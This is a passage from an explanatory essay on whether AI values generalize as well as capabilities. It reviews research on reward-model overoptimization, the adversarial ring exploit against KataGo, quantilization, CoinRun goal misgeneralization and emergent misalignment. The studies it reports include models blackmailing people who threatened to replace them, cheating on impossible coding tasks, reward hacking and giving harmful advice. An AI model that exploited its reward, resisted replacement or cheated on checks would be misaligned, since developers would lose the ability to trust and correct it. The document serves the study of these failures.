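Millidge lists other advantages that developers have over evolution. They choose the network's design and training method, could raise an AI in simulations where they control all its data, and can test it far more thoroughly. With good enough tools, they could also watch its concepts form and remove bad ones. Soares grants that people who can foresee a problem and adjust training have a better chance than natural selection did, though he found the proposals of 2022 unconvincing. Control over data is also less useful than it sounds, as the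 Gemini model's persistent traits showed. All these advantages belong to whoever runs the training, so an AI that chooses its successor's data and training method takes over some of them.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and then chooses their innate drives, making injury painful so they will avoid it and sugar pleasant so they will eat it. She tests some humans in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, then leaves and returns in 2025.

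Much of what Ev finds would surprise her. Some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others dislike the appetite or fertility she gave them and take drugs to change it. The drive to explore that she gave people now leads them to stay indoors playing video games. Byrnes notes that many inventions, from ice cream to fentanyl, satisfy the old drives more directly than anything in Ev's tests did. He thinks people's social instincts have held up better because technology can't yet exploit them as well, and he worries that artificial friends will change that.

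The story keeps the parts of human history that resemble AI development. A designer, Ev, deliberately chooses the drives, tests them in one environment, and releases learners who invent options she never tested. The story leaves out the blind search and the billions of discarded learners that Pope objects to. It also avoids the dispute over evolution's goal, because Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised if humans replaced their DNA with a synthetic substitute. She might be pleased or horrified, since either preference could have led her to the same design. AI developers do have intentions, so for them a surprise could be a failure.

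Ev is also more careless than a developer needs to be. Byrnes hopes AI programmers will foresee more than she did, but he points out that ice cream is obvious only in hindsight. He gives more weight to her absence, since she spent 100,000 years on Mount Olympus, while developers can supervise their systems as they run. He says such supervision would make a real difference. How much depends on whether people can keep up with what an AI is inventing.

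The story best fits an agent that keeps learning from a few built-in rewards. It fits today's language models less well because they get much of their character from human writing, as if Ev had raised the first humans on books about what she wanted. Those humans might still have invented ice cream, but they would have known that she wouldn't approve.

### What one case can establish

Evolution selected strongly for reproductive success, but it produced humans who want other things and who did not wish to correct the mismatch when they discovered it. This shows that neither intelligence nor an understanding of the original aim guarantees the right values.

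The human case isn't enough to refute Millidge's argument, which requires values and skills to come from the same kind of learning. In humans, basic drives come from the brain's steering subsystem, while skills come from its learning subsystem. So the human case is a better warning about AIs with simple, fixed rewards than about AIs with large reward models that keep learning.

Nor can one case show how likely a gap is. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, starts at 1/2 when nothing is known. After one trial with one gap, it gives

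(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

Even if AI training were the same kind of process as evolution, the human example would move someone with no other information only from 50% to 67%. Every difference that Pope and Millidge identify makes the shift smaller. Cannell acknowledges a further problem with his optimistic reading, which is that if intelligence had driven humans to extinction, nobody would be here to observe it.

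Dog breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training than human evolution is, because breeders choose the traits they want. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes a hypothetical in which people breed dogs until they are superintelligent. The dogs might replace humans with ideal owners who loved and played with them more than any person could. So deliberate selection for devotion to people could still go wrong. But the breeders would have many generations to notice where that devotion was heading and breed for something better. Natural selection never made such a correction, so human evolution can't show how well one would work.

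## What happens when a strong planner optimizes a learnt utility function?

Experiments on reward models can test Millidge's argument more directly than human history can. They matter because a utility function can be accurate on average and still fail when a planner optimizes it, as happened with the hospital planner that left a ward unstaffed. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to pick one that the function overrates, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

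### Why average accuracy is not enough

A simple case shows how the damage depends on the amount of search. Suppose ordinary plans are worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and the utility function scores them all correctly. One plan in 1,000 is worthless, but the function gives it a 12. If the planner draws n plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, the average true worth of its choice is

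10 · n/(n + 1) · 0.999ⁿ.

Here 10n/(n + 1) is the average worth of the best of n ordinary plans, and 0.999ⁿ is the chance that none of the n plans is misjudged.

| Plans compared | Chance that a misjudged plan is among them | Average true worth of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The utility function is equally accurate in every row, with an average error of 0.012 points per plan. Comparing 30 plans nearly doubles the result of picking one at random. Comparing 10,000 gives a worthless plan almost every time, with a score of 12.

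Millidge recognizes this problem and describes the planner as an adversary of the reward model. The planner can often get a high score more easily by doing something weird that was not in the reward model's training data than by doing the task well. Even with a perfect utility function, a planner exploits errors in its world model in the same way, but those errors show up when the plan fails.

A reward model therefore has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization will lead to, not only on the kind of data that people have already labelled, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested how much this difference matters. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before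 choosing between two stories, and "Answer-Only" judges just gave a verdict. They used a larger judge, with 32 billion weights, as a proxy for true quality.

The Thinking judges agreed with the large judge more often than the Answer-Only judges did on a fixed set of stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by the Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak. Accuracy also predicted writer quality poorly across successive versions of one Thinking judge. A version that was 79% accurate trained a better writer than a later version that was 82% accurate.

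It is less clear that the Answer-Only judges produced better stories. The large judge was also an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, it preferred the Answer-Only stories in just 42 of 80 comparisons.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is an example, where optimizing a proxy score too hard makes results on the true goal worse while the score still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used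 this gold model to label the better answer in each pair, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used KL divergence, which is 0 if the policy still gives every answer with the same probability as it did at the start and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n sampling,

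KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward since the start, the results fitted these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

The number a describes how well optimization works at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the true reward as optimization continues. The best-of-n formula came from tests with n up to 1,000 and then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

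Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which takes about 147 samples. Halving b moves the peak to d = 4.

| d | Samples needed | Gain with b = 0.25 | Gain with b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The better reward model doubles the largest possible gain in true reward, but reaching that gain takes 24 million samples. With the worse reward model, the true reward is back at its starting level after 24 million samples.

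In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew. This supports Millidge's hope that a reward model that grows with the rest of a self-improving AI could withstand more optimization. But the peak never disappeared, so developers would still need to know where it was.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then

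expected true gain = proxy gain · (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the score is real improvement, and more optimization never does harm. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

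Random errors in a learnt utility function can still spoil the result if a few of them are enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are common enough to dominate, as in the distribution of wealth. They proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, stronger optimization can raise true utility without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score without becoming any more useful than it was at the start.

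Penalizing the policy for its KL divergence from the starting policy is a common safeguard, but it doesn't rule this out. The policy can give hugely overrated answers so rarely that the penalty stays small. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But their positive result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt holds in practice. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty improved true reward no more than stopping training early did.

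Developers can do better by collecting fresh judgements as the policy changes and retraining the reward model on them. If they divide the optimization into k equal stages, the reinforcement-learning formula has an extra term, b · d · log k. With a at 1, b at 0.25 and d at 10, the gain is 4.2 in one stage and 10 in ten stages. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the fresh judgements are as good as the first ones. With a self-improving AI, people would have to judge behavior that is less familiar at each stage.

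### How much feedback strong optimization needs

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* connects the safe amount of optimization to the amount of feedback. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The formula comes from the fact that the best of m random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A policy with budget K can be about as selective as someone choosing from eᴷ answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. The smaller of eᴷ and 2M therefore determines the gain.

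Developers should therefore set K to about log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the feedback, while a larger one risks overoptimization. Using a budget K fully takes about eᴷ comparisons, so each extra unit of K requires about 2.7 times as many. Doubling the gain takes four times the budget, which raises the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

This is less alarming for best-of-n sampling, where the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning can use up the budget much faster, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there is no penalty. It also needs more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so budgets for the two methods aren't directly comparable.

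The theory leaves out most of what Millidge relies on. It assumes that knowing how good one answer is doesn't help predict how good any other is, whereas a neural network generalizes between similar answers. Even so, real reward models followed the predicted curve closely in the experiments, including when noise reversed a third of the labels. But a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well over the range tested, in which the number of comparisons varied only 500-fold. If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it would take a million comparisons rather than a trillion.

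The law would apply to any quality that a model learns from comparisons, so skills have an advantage over values only where feedback on them is easier to produce. For example, a proof checker could check a trillion proofs, but people could not make that many careful judgements.

### Do stronger policies exploit a reward model sooner?

A self-improving AI would optimize better as well as for longer. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights against the same reward model and found that the larger one didn't overoptimize faster, contrary to their expectation. It started out better and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. If this held generally, greater capability would not by itself make a reward model easier to exploit.

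The story-writing experiments in 2026 had a different result. With a Thinking judge of 4 billion weights, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. A policy with 4 billion weights peaked near step 320. The largest policy, with 8 billion, reached the highest peak but began to decline after about step 130. With an Answer-Only judge of the same size, the largest policy did best and peaked at step 450.

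These findings don't directly contradict each other. The larger policies peaked earlier as measured in training steps, and a larger policy might reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, although in the 2022 experiments it took more. Raychev and colleagues caution that their results don't show why the larger policies declined sooner, and their error estimates leave out variation between training runs. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes.

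A third paper, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found the opposite in models that work with images as well as text. Larger models exploited flaws in the reward less often, though the largest, with 32 billion weights, still did so 11.9% of the time under the better of two rewards. Together, the results suggest that the effect of policy size depends heavily on the judge, so a developer can't assume that a reward model that is safe with one generation of models will be safe with the next.

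None of the policies in the 2022 experiments was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may no longer hold once policies can do so.

### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

Go provides an example of how a deliberate search for errors can affect a very good learnt evaluation. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from each position. The network learnt from an enormous number of games that KataGo played against itself, all scored correctly under the rules of Go.

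Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. Its training used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

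This opponent is like a planner, and KataGo's network is like a utility function, because the opponent searches for situations that the network misjudges. Ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness. A Go expert on the research team learnt the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the improved program never lost to the original opponent. But when they trained that opponent further, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the ring. They then trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final attacker won 90% of games, or 42% when the defender searched much more. A program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of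 games to another version of the attack.

These failures are evidence against relying on average skill, or on a few patches, to make a learnt evaluation safe, but they don't show that a robust one is impossible. Defending against any particular attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program trained against enough varied attacks might become fully robust.

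More search helps because KataGo can look ahead to positions where the ring is gone and its mistake is obvious. When it examined 10 million positions before each move, its opponent's win rate fell to 72%. More search doesn't expose errors in a planner's utility function this way, because the same function scores every future the planner considers.

In another respect, Go is harsher than ordinary AI training, since someone built the opponent to find KataGo's mistakes. But an AI that learns by raising its score also benefits from finding mistakes in its reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research institute FAR AI, therefore rates the risk of exploitation as high for training against a learnt reward model, and low to medium for training an AI to imitate examples. These ratings are subjective, but the difference makes sense because an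 AI that copies examples gains little from exploiting a reward model's mistakes.

### Would an overoptimizing AI be incoherent?

Millidge accepts that a planner may exploit errors in its reward model. He thinks the AI would then act incoherently rather than steadily pursue an alien goal, because the highest-scoring plans would be fitted to noise. On this view, the quality of an AI's utility model would limit how much optimization power it could use, and an AI with a badly broken utility function would act too erratically to carry out a long plan for taking over the world.

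This would be right if the errors were mostly unrelated. Suppose an AI runs a factory and makes a new plan every morning. On Monday, an error makes it overrate building a warehouse, so it buys land. On Tuesday, a different error makes it overrate holding cash, so it sells the land and has made no progress. A long project, including a bid for power, needs scores that stay consistent for months.

However, many of the errors that optimization finds follow a regular pattern. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions with a score based on surface features. The model became wordy, used more citations and jargon, and never committed itself to an answer. This behavior was perfectly consistent, but it made the model useless as a lawyer. The paper proves that refusing to commit is the best policy if such a score has no penalty for abstaining.

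The story-writing experiments also showed consistency, where one policy, at its peak, opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The ring trick worked against several other Go programs as well as KataGo, so it was not specific to one network. Simple noise also cannot explain the fall in true reward in the 2022 experiments.

If developers freeze the utility function, its errors will also stay the same. Millidge wants the function to keep learning, which would change some of the errors and make it harder for an AI to pursue any one of them for long. But continued learning could also cause good values to drift. How erratic an AI's failures will be is therefore an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure this in large models.

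Millidge's proposed limit on optimization power also combines a limit on how much optimization helps people with a limit on how much an AI can optimize. The peak in the best-of-n formula is a limit of the first kind. Past the peak, the true reward falls, but the policy can still optimize further and the proxy score keeps rising. A poor utility function limits an AI's power only if it also damages the AI's ability to carry out its plans, and a planner with a good world model can carry out a badly chosen plan very well.

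*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. According to the paper, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, but developers have to impose that limit.

A better reason for optimism is that an AI doesn't have to search for the highest possible score. Someone choosing between three research projects might overrate one because she was in a bad mood when she considered the others, but the mistake would probably be small. An AI that picked the best of a few plans similar to ones that had worked before would make mistakes of about the same size. If it cared about the outcome rather than the score, it would also have a reason to avoid searches that mostly turn up plans it overrates. But like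 any AI that avoids the unfamiliar, it would give up much of the benefit of self-improvement.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Millidge suggests that an AI should learn how uncertain its utility model is and use quantilization, which means choosing at random from among the better plans instead of always taking the top one. A quantilizer begins with a base distribution, P, of plans that its developers broadly trust, such as those a sensible person might propose. It keeps the top-scoring share, q, and picks from that share at random. Leaving aside ties, the formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives each plan x in the top share the probability

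Q(x) = P(x)/q.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If q is 10%, a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, even if you can't tell which apple is rotten.

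In the earlier example, with one misjudged plan in 1,000, a quantilizer with q at 10% picks a misjudged plan only 1% of the time. Its choices are worth 9.4 on average, about as much as the best result from comparing a fixed number of plans. This holds even if it considers a million plans, whereas a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan would almost certainly choose a worthless one.

Setting q is difficult. Lowering it to 1% raises the average score from 9.5 to 10.2 but reduces the average true worth to 9.0. At 0.1%, the average score is 12 and the true worth is 0, because every plan in the top share is misjudged. *Embedded Agency* cautions that developers can keep adjusting a parameter like this because it seems to improve performance, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

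Developers also need a base distribution they can trust. Records of what people do might provide one for office work, but not for designing an AI more capable than any that exists. Small risks also add up. An AI with a 1% chance of making a disastrous choice in each decision has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 independent decisions.

Millidge argues that a well-calibrated utility model would be so uncertain far from its training data that the AI would have almost no preference between actions. He considers this almost certainly safe. It probably is if the AI has yet to start a task, but choosing controls at random halfway through landing an aircraft would be a disaster.

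Like the cautious scoring rule, this remedy fails if the utility model is overconfident, as KataGo was about its rings. Developers could train attackers to find such blind spots, as the Go researchers did, but that would make the AI cautious only about the kinds of mistakes the attackers found.

Even a well-designed quantilizer might not remain one after self-improvement. According to *Embedded Agency*, it has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it changes itself or builds a new agent. A successor that always took the highest-scoring plan would usually score higher on the same utility function, so plans to build one could easily be among the top fraction of plans from which the quantilizer chooses.

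## Does aligned behaviour carry over to situations unlike the training?

Overoptimization can spoil an AI's behavior even on familiar tasks. To see how an AI behaves on unfamiliar ones, researchers train it in one kind of situation and then test it in situations less and less like the training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presents the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the best known, an agent learnt to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Only the coin earned points, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places instead, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin.

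This is still the clearest case of a capability generalizing without the goal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the idea. Researchers can count two kinds of failure separately in the game. An agent that dies or gets stuck has lost its skill, while one that reaches the end without the coin has kept its skill but pursued something else. The agent was correctly rewarded for coins and nothing else, so a faulty reward model can't explain the failure. Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent running right will hit some of them by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the normally trained agent did only slightly better.

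This experiment is only limited evidence against Millidge, though, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent had no reason to prefer the first. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves generally that when training is ambiguous between two very different goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. Even perfect labels don't remove the ambiguity, because an AI could learn to give either the correct answer or the one its engineers would give.

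A finding about the CoinRun agent's two learnt parts is more awkward for Millidge. The actor chooses the moves and learns from the critic, a value function that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest scores to positions beside the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall passable. The actor reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, away from the positions the critic scored highest. The two parts had learnt different wrong goals, so an AI's judgement and its behaviour can generalize differently even when they are trained together.

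In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, some with colors and shapes it had never seen. The training didn't determine which object in a pair to prefer, but the agents' choices were mostly consistent. After fitting one score to each object, Brown and Young could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had left out of the fitting. Millidge expects an AI with a faulty utility function to act incoherently far from its training data, but these agents' accidental preferences were stable enough to guide their choices, though the agents were small and the mazes simple.

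The preferences themselves are harder to predict. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learnt to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it chose by colour. Brown and Young's agents usually chose by shape. Agents trained on a second goal also kept some preference for the first, which could stop a new preference from forming. But Brown and Young built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, so developers may eventually be able to forecast this kind of generalization.

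### How many exceptions training needs

The CoinRun failure is easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learnt to collect them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a few exceptions may not be enough. Let α be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behavior, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most one point in each of those situations and nothing in the others, so

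average loss from pursuing the proxy ≤ α.

Training never finds the perfect policy. If it stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score, the agent can end up pursuing a proxy goal whenever α, the share of training situations that reveal the difference between the proxy and the intended goal, is no bigger than ε. If one situation in 1,000 is revealing, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 points on average, which its developers could easily mistake for ordinary imperfection. In the experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese or for chests to open. To teach the intended goal, ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels in two of the games and 1% in the third.

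Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls short whenever the cheese is somewhere new, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. The strongest version worked well even when only one training level in 100,000 was of this kind.

The method could improve as AI does, since a more capable system would be a better adversary. But the strongest version relied on calculating the exact best possible score in every level. A version that used an estimate did worse than ordinary training in the game with chests. The method also assumes a reliable reward in the rare situations. Developers have one for finding cheese, but often not for questions of value.

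### Reading about well-behaved AIs

Some of the text that language models learn from describes AIs that turn on people. Researchers worry that a model could learn from it that AIs are supposed to behave this way, and then do so itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AIs cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

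OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment that used some of the same documents on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on text and its later training on tasks. One copy of the model read 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens (words and pieces of words), about AIs that choose the aligned action. A second copy read the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped the stage. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. In one of them, an AI that checks another AI's code in a data center chooses honesty over deception.

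All three copies then went through the same reasoning training on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect. The copies scored similarly on graduate-level science questions and programming contests, so general ability would not explain any difference in their behaviour.

The first tests were multiple-choice questions about AIs in situations like those in the documents. As expected, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs did best, followed by the copy given no extra documents, and then the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents a little less.

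On seven chat tests, the order mostly disappeared. The two copies trained on extra documents differed clearly on only two of the tests. The copy trained on aligned documents was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the copy trained on misaligned documents showed more concern for human well-being in difficult cases. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without extra documents. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

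In the last tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others set programming tasks that were impossible to complete without cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

The documents had less effect on the models' conduct in situations less like the training, and this was true of the bad documents as well as the good ones. So reading about good AIs did not secure good conduct in distant situations. But as the models' skills grew during the reasoning training, their conduct improved on every chat test except blackmail. These results are too narrow to show that capabilities generalized and values didn't. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and allows that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

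### Rewarding good conduct directly

A second OpenAI study from 2026 had a more hopeful result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for good behavior in realistic conversations. They listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations for each trait in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants to brighten the lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are working. A good response is to look for a workaround first, or to update only a few robots that are charging.

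These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it standard. On 53 outside tests of alignment and benefit to users, the model trained on the conversations did better on 44, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model also did at least as well as the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

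A narrower version of the experiment is better evidence of how far aligned behaviour carries over. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model in which the 5% came only from health conversations, and tested it on 19 measures unrelated to health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of them. On the impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The model learned to be honest about medicines and also cheated less at programming, so something carried over between two subjects that otherwise have little in common.

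The improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded. With the original reward, the model improved on seven of ten representative outside tests. When they kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it showed no significant improvement on any of the ten.

Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the comparison model, though refusing is sometimes the right answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases in which neither model refused, and still found an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those 20 tests measured the trained traits, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. The gain was roughly zero on a test for scheming and another for deception in the model's written reasoning, which are two of the failures that matter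 most in a system that helps to build its successor.

The tests may also be closer to the training than they look. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that cheating at programming and lying about medicine could both depend on one underlying tendency toward dishonesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis. If it is right, training could improve many kinds of conduct at once, but a test that looks unfamiliar to people could still be close to the training for the model.

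### Bad behavior spreads too

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues found that one bad habit can spread in the same way. They trained a model to write code with security holes when users asked for programming help. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

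This supports part of Millidge's view. A small amount of training on code changed what the model did on subjects the training never touched, so its values can't be just a list of habits tied to particular prompts. But they did not generalize as anyone intended. The examples were consistent with both an assistant that writes bad code but is otherwise decent and an assistant that is bad in general. In Qureshi's interview, Evans suggests that the second is a more familiar character in the text a model first learns from, so training arrives at it more easily. As in CoinRun, the training data allowed more than one outcome, and something other than the developers' wishes determined which one the model learned.

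Evans expects good behavior to spread from narrow training too, and the health experiment fits that. He thinks this will be less useful than it sounds, because developers want a very particular kind of good behavior and almost any departure from it is bad. Anthropic, for example, uses a constitution of about 100 pages to describe the behavior it wants from its Claude models. If a billion people use a model and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a seriously harmful response, about a million people will get one. A general drift toward goodness would not make a model reliable enough to prevent this.

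The spread of misalignment is also uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict it before the harmful training began. They recorded a model's internal activity, h(x), on a test prompt x, along with its average activity, μ, on the prompts in the harmful data, and defined

distance = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where the cosine is close to 1 when the two patterns point the same way. After the training, prompts further from the data drew less harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The figure probably flatters the method, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that a model's activity before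 the harmful training could predict its later alignment scores.

Changing the format had as much effect as changing the subject. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and this cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. They conclude that the model isn't switching to an evil character, since models instructed to play one didn't become less misaligned as situations grew less like the training. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model could also learn a character that appears only in certain contexts.

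Dubiński and colleagues found cases like this. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python program. Training on up to 10,000 good examples after the bad ones didn't remove the problem either. Developers who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have thought them safe.

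### Why the results differ

OpenAI's two studies shared some kinds of test, including the impossible programming tasks, so the choice of tests can't fully explain why the effects of rewarding good conduct carried over and those of reading documents about it did not. More likely, the difference arose because the rewards acted on the model's own behaviour. They were also given during reinforcement learning, whereas the model read the documents beforehand, so the documents' effect had to last through all of that training.

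Anthropic's researchers have had more success with documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Blackmail was also one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's aligned documents helped, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's documents also differed in content, showing AIs choosing well or badly in one family of fictional scenarios, while many of Anthropic's explained what Claude in particular is meant to be like and why.

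Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that when training examples fit more than one value, explanations can determine which one a model learns. They trained two models on identical conversations expressing tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before this training, one model had read documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and it later preferred cheaper art and transport. The other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things, and it later took more pro-American positions on politics.

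In a more serious test, an AI agent faced being replaced. The same method cut its rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents alone nor the example conversations alone came close to these reductions. OpenAI's models had no such examples of good conduct to connect the documents to. However, Li, Wichers and colleagues caution that the documents' advantage may shrink with heavy reasoning training, which OpenAI's models had.

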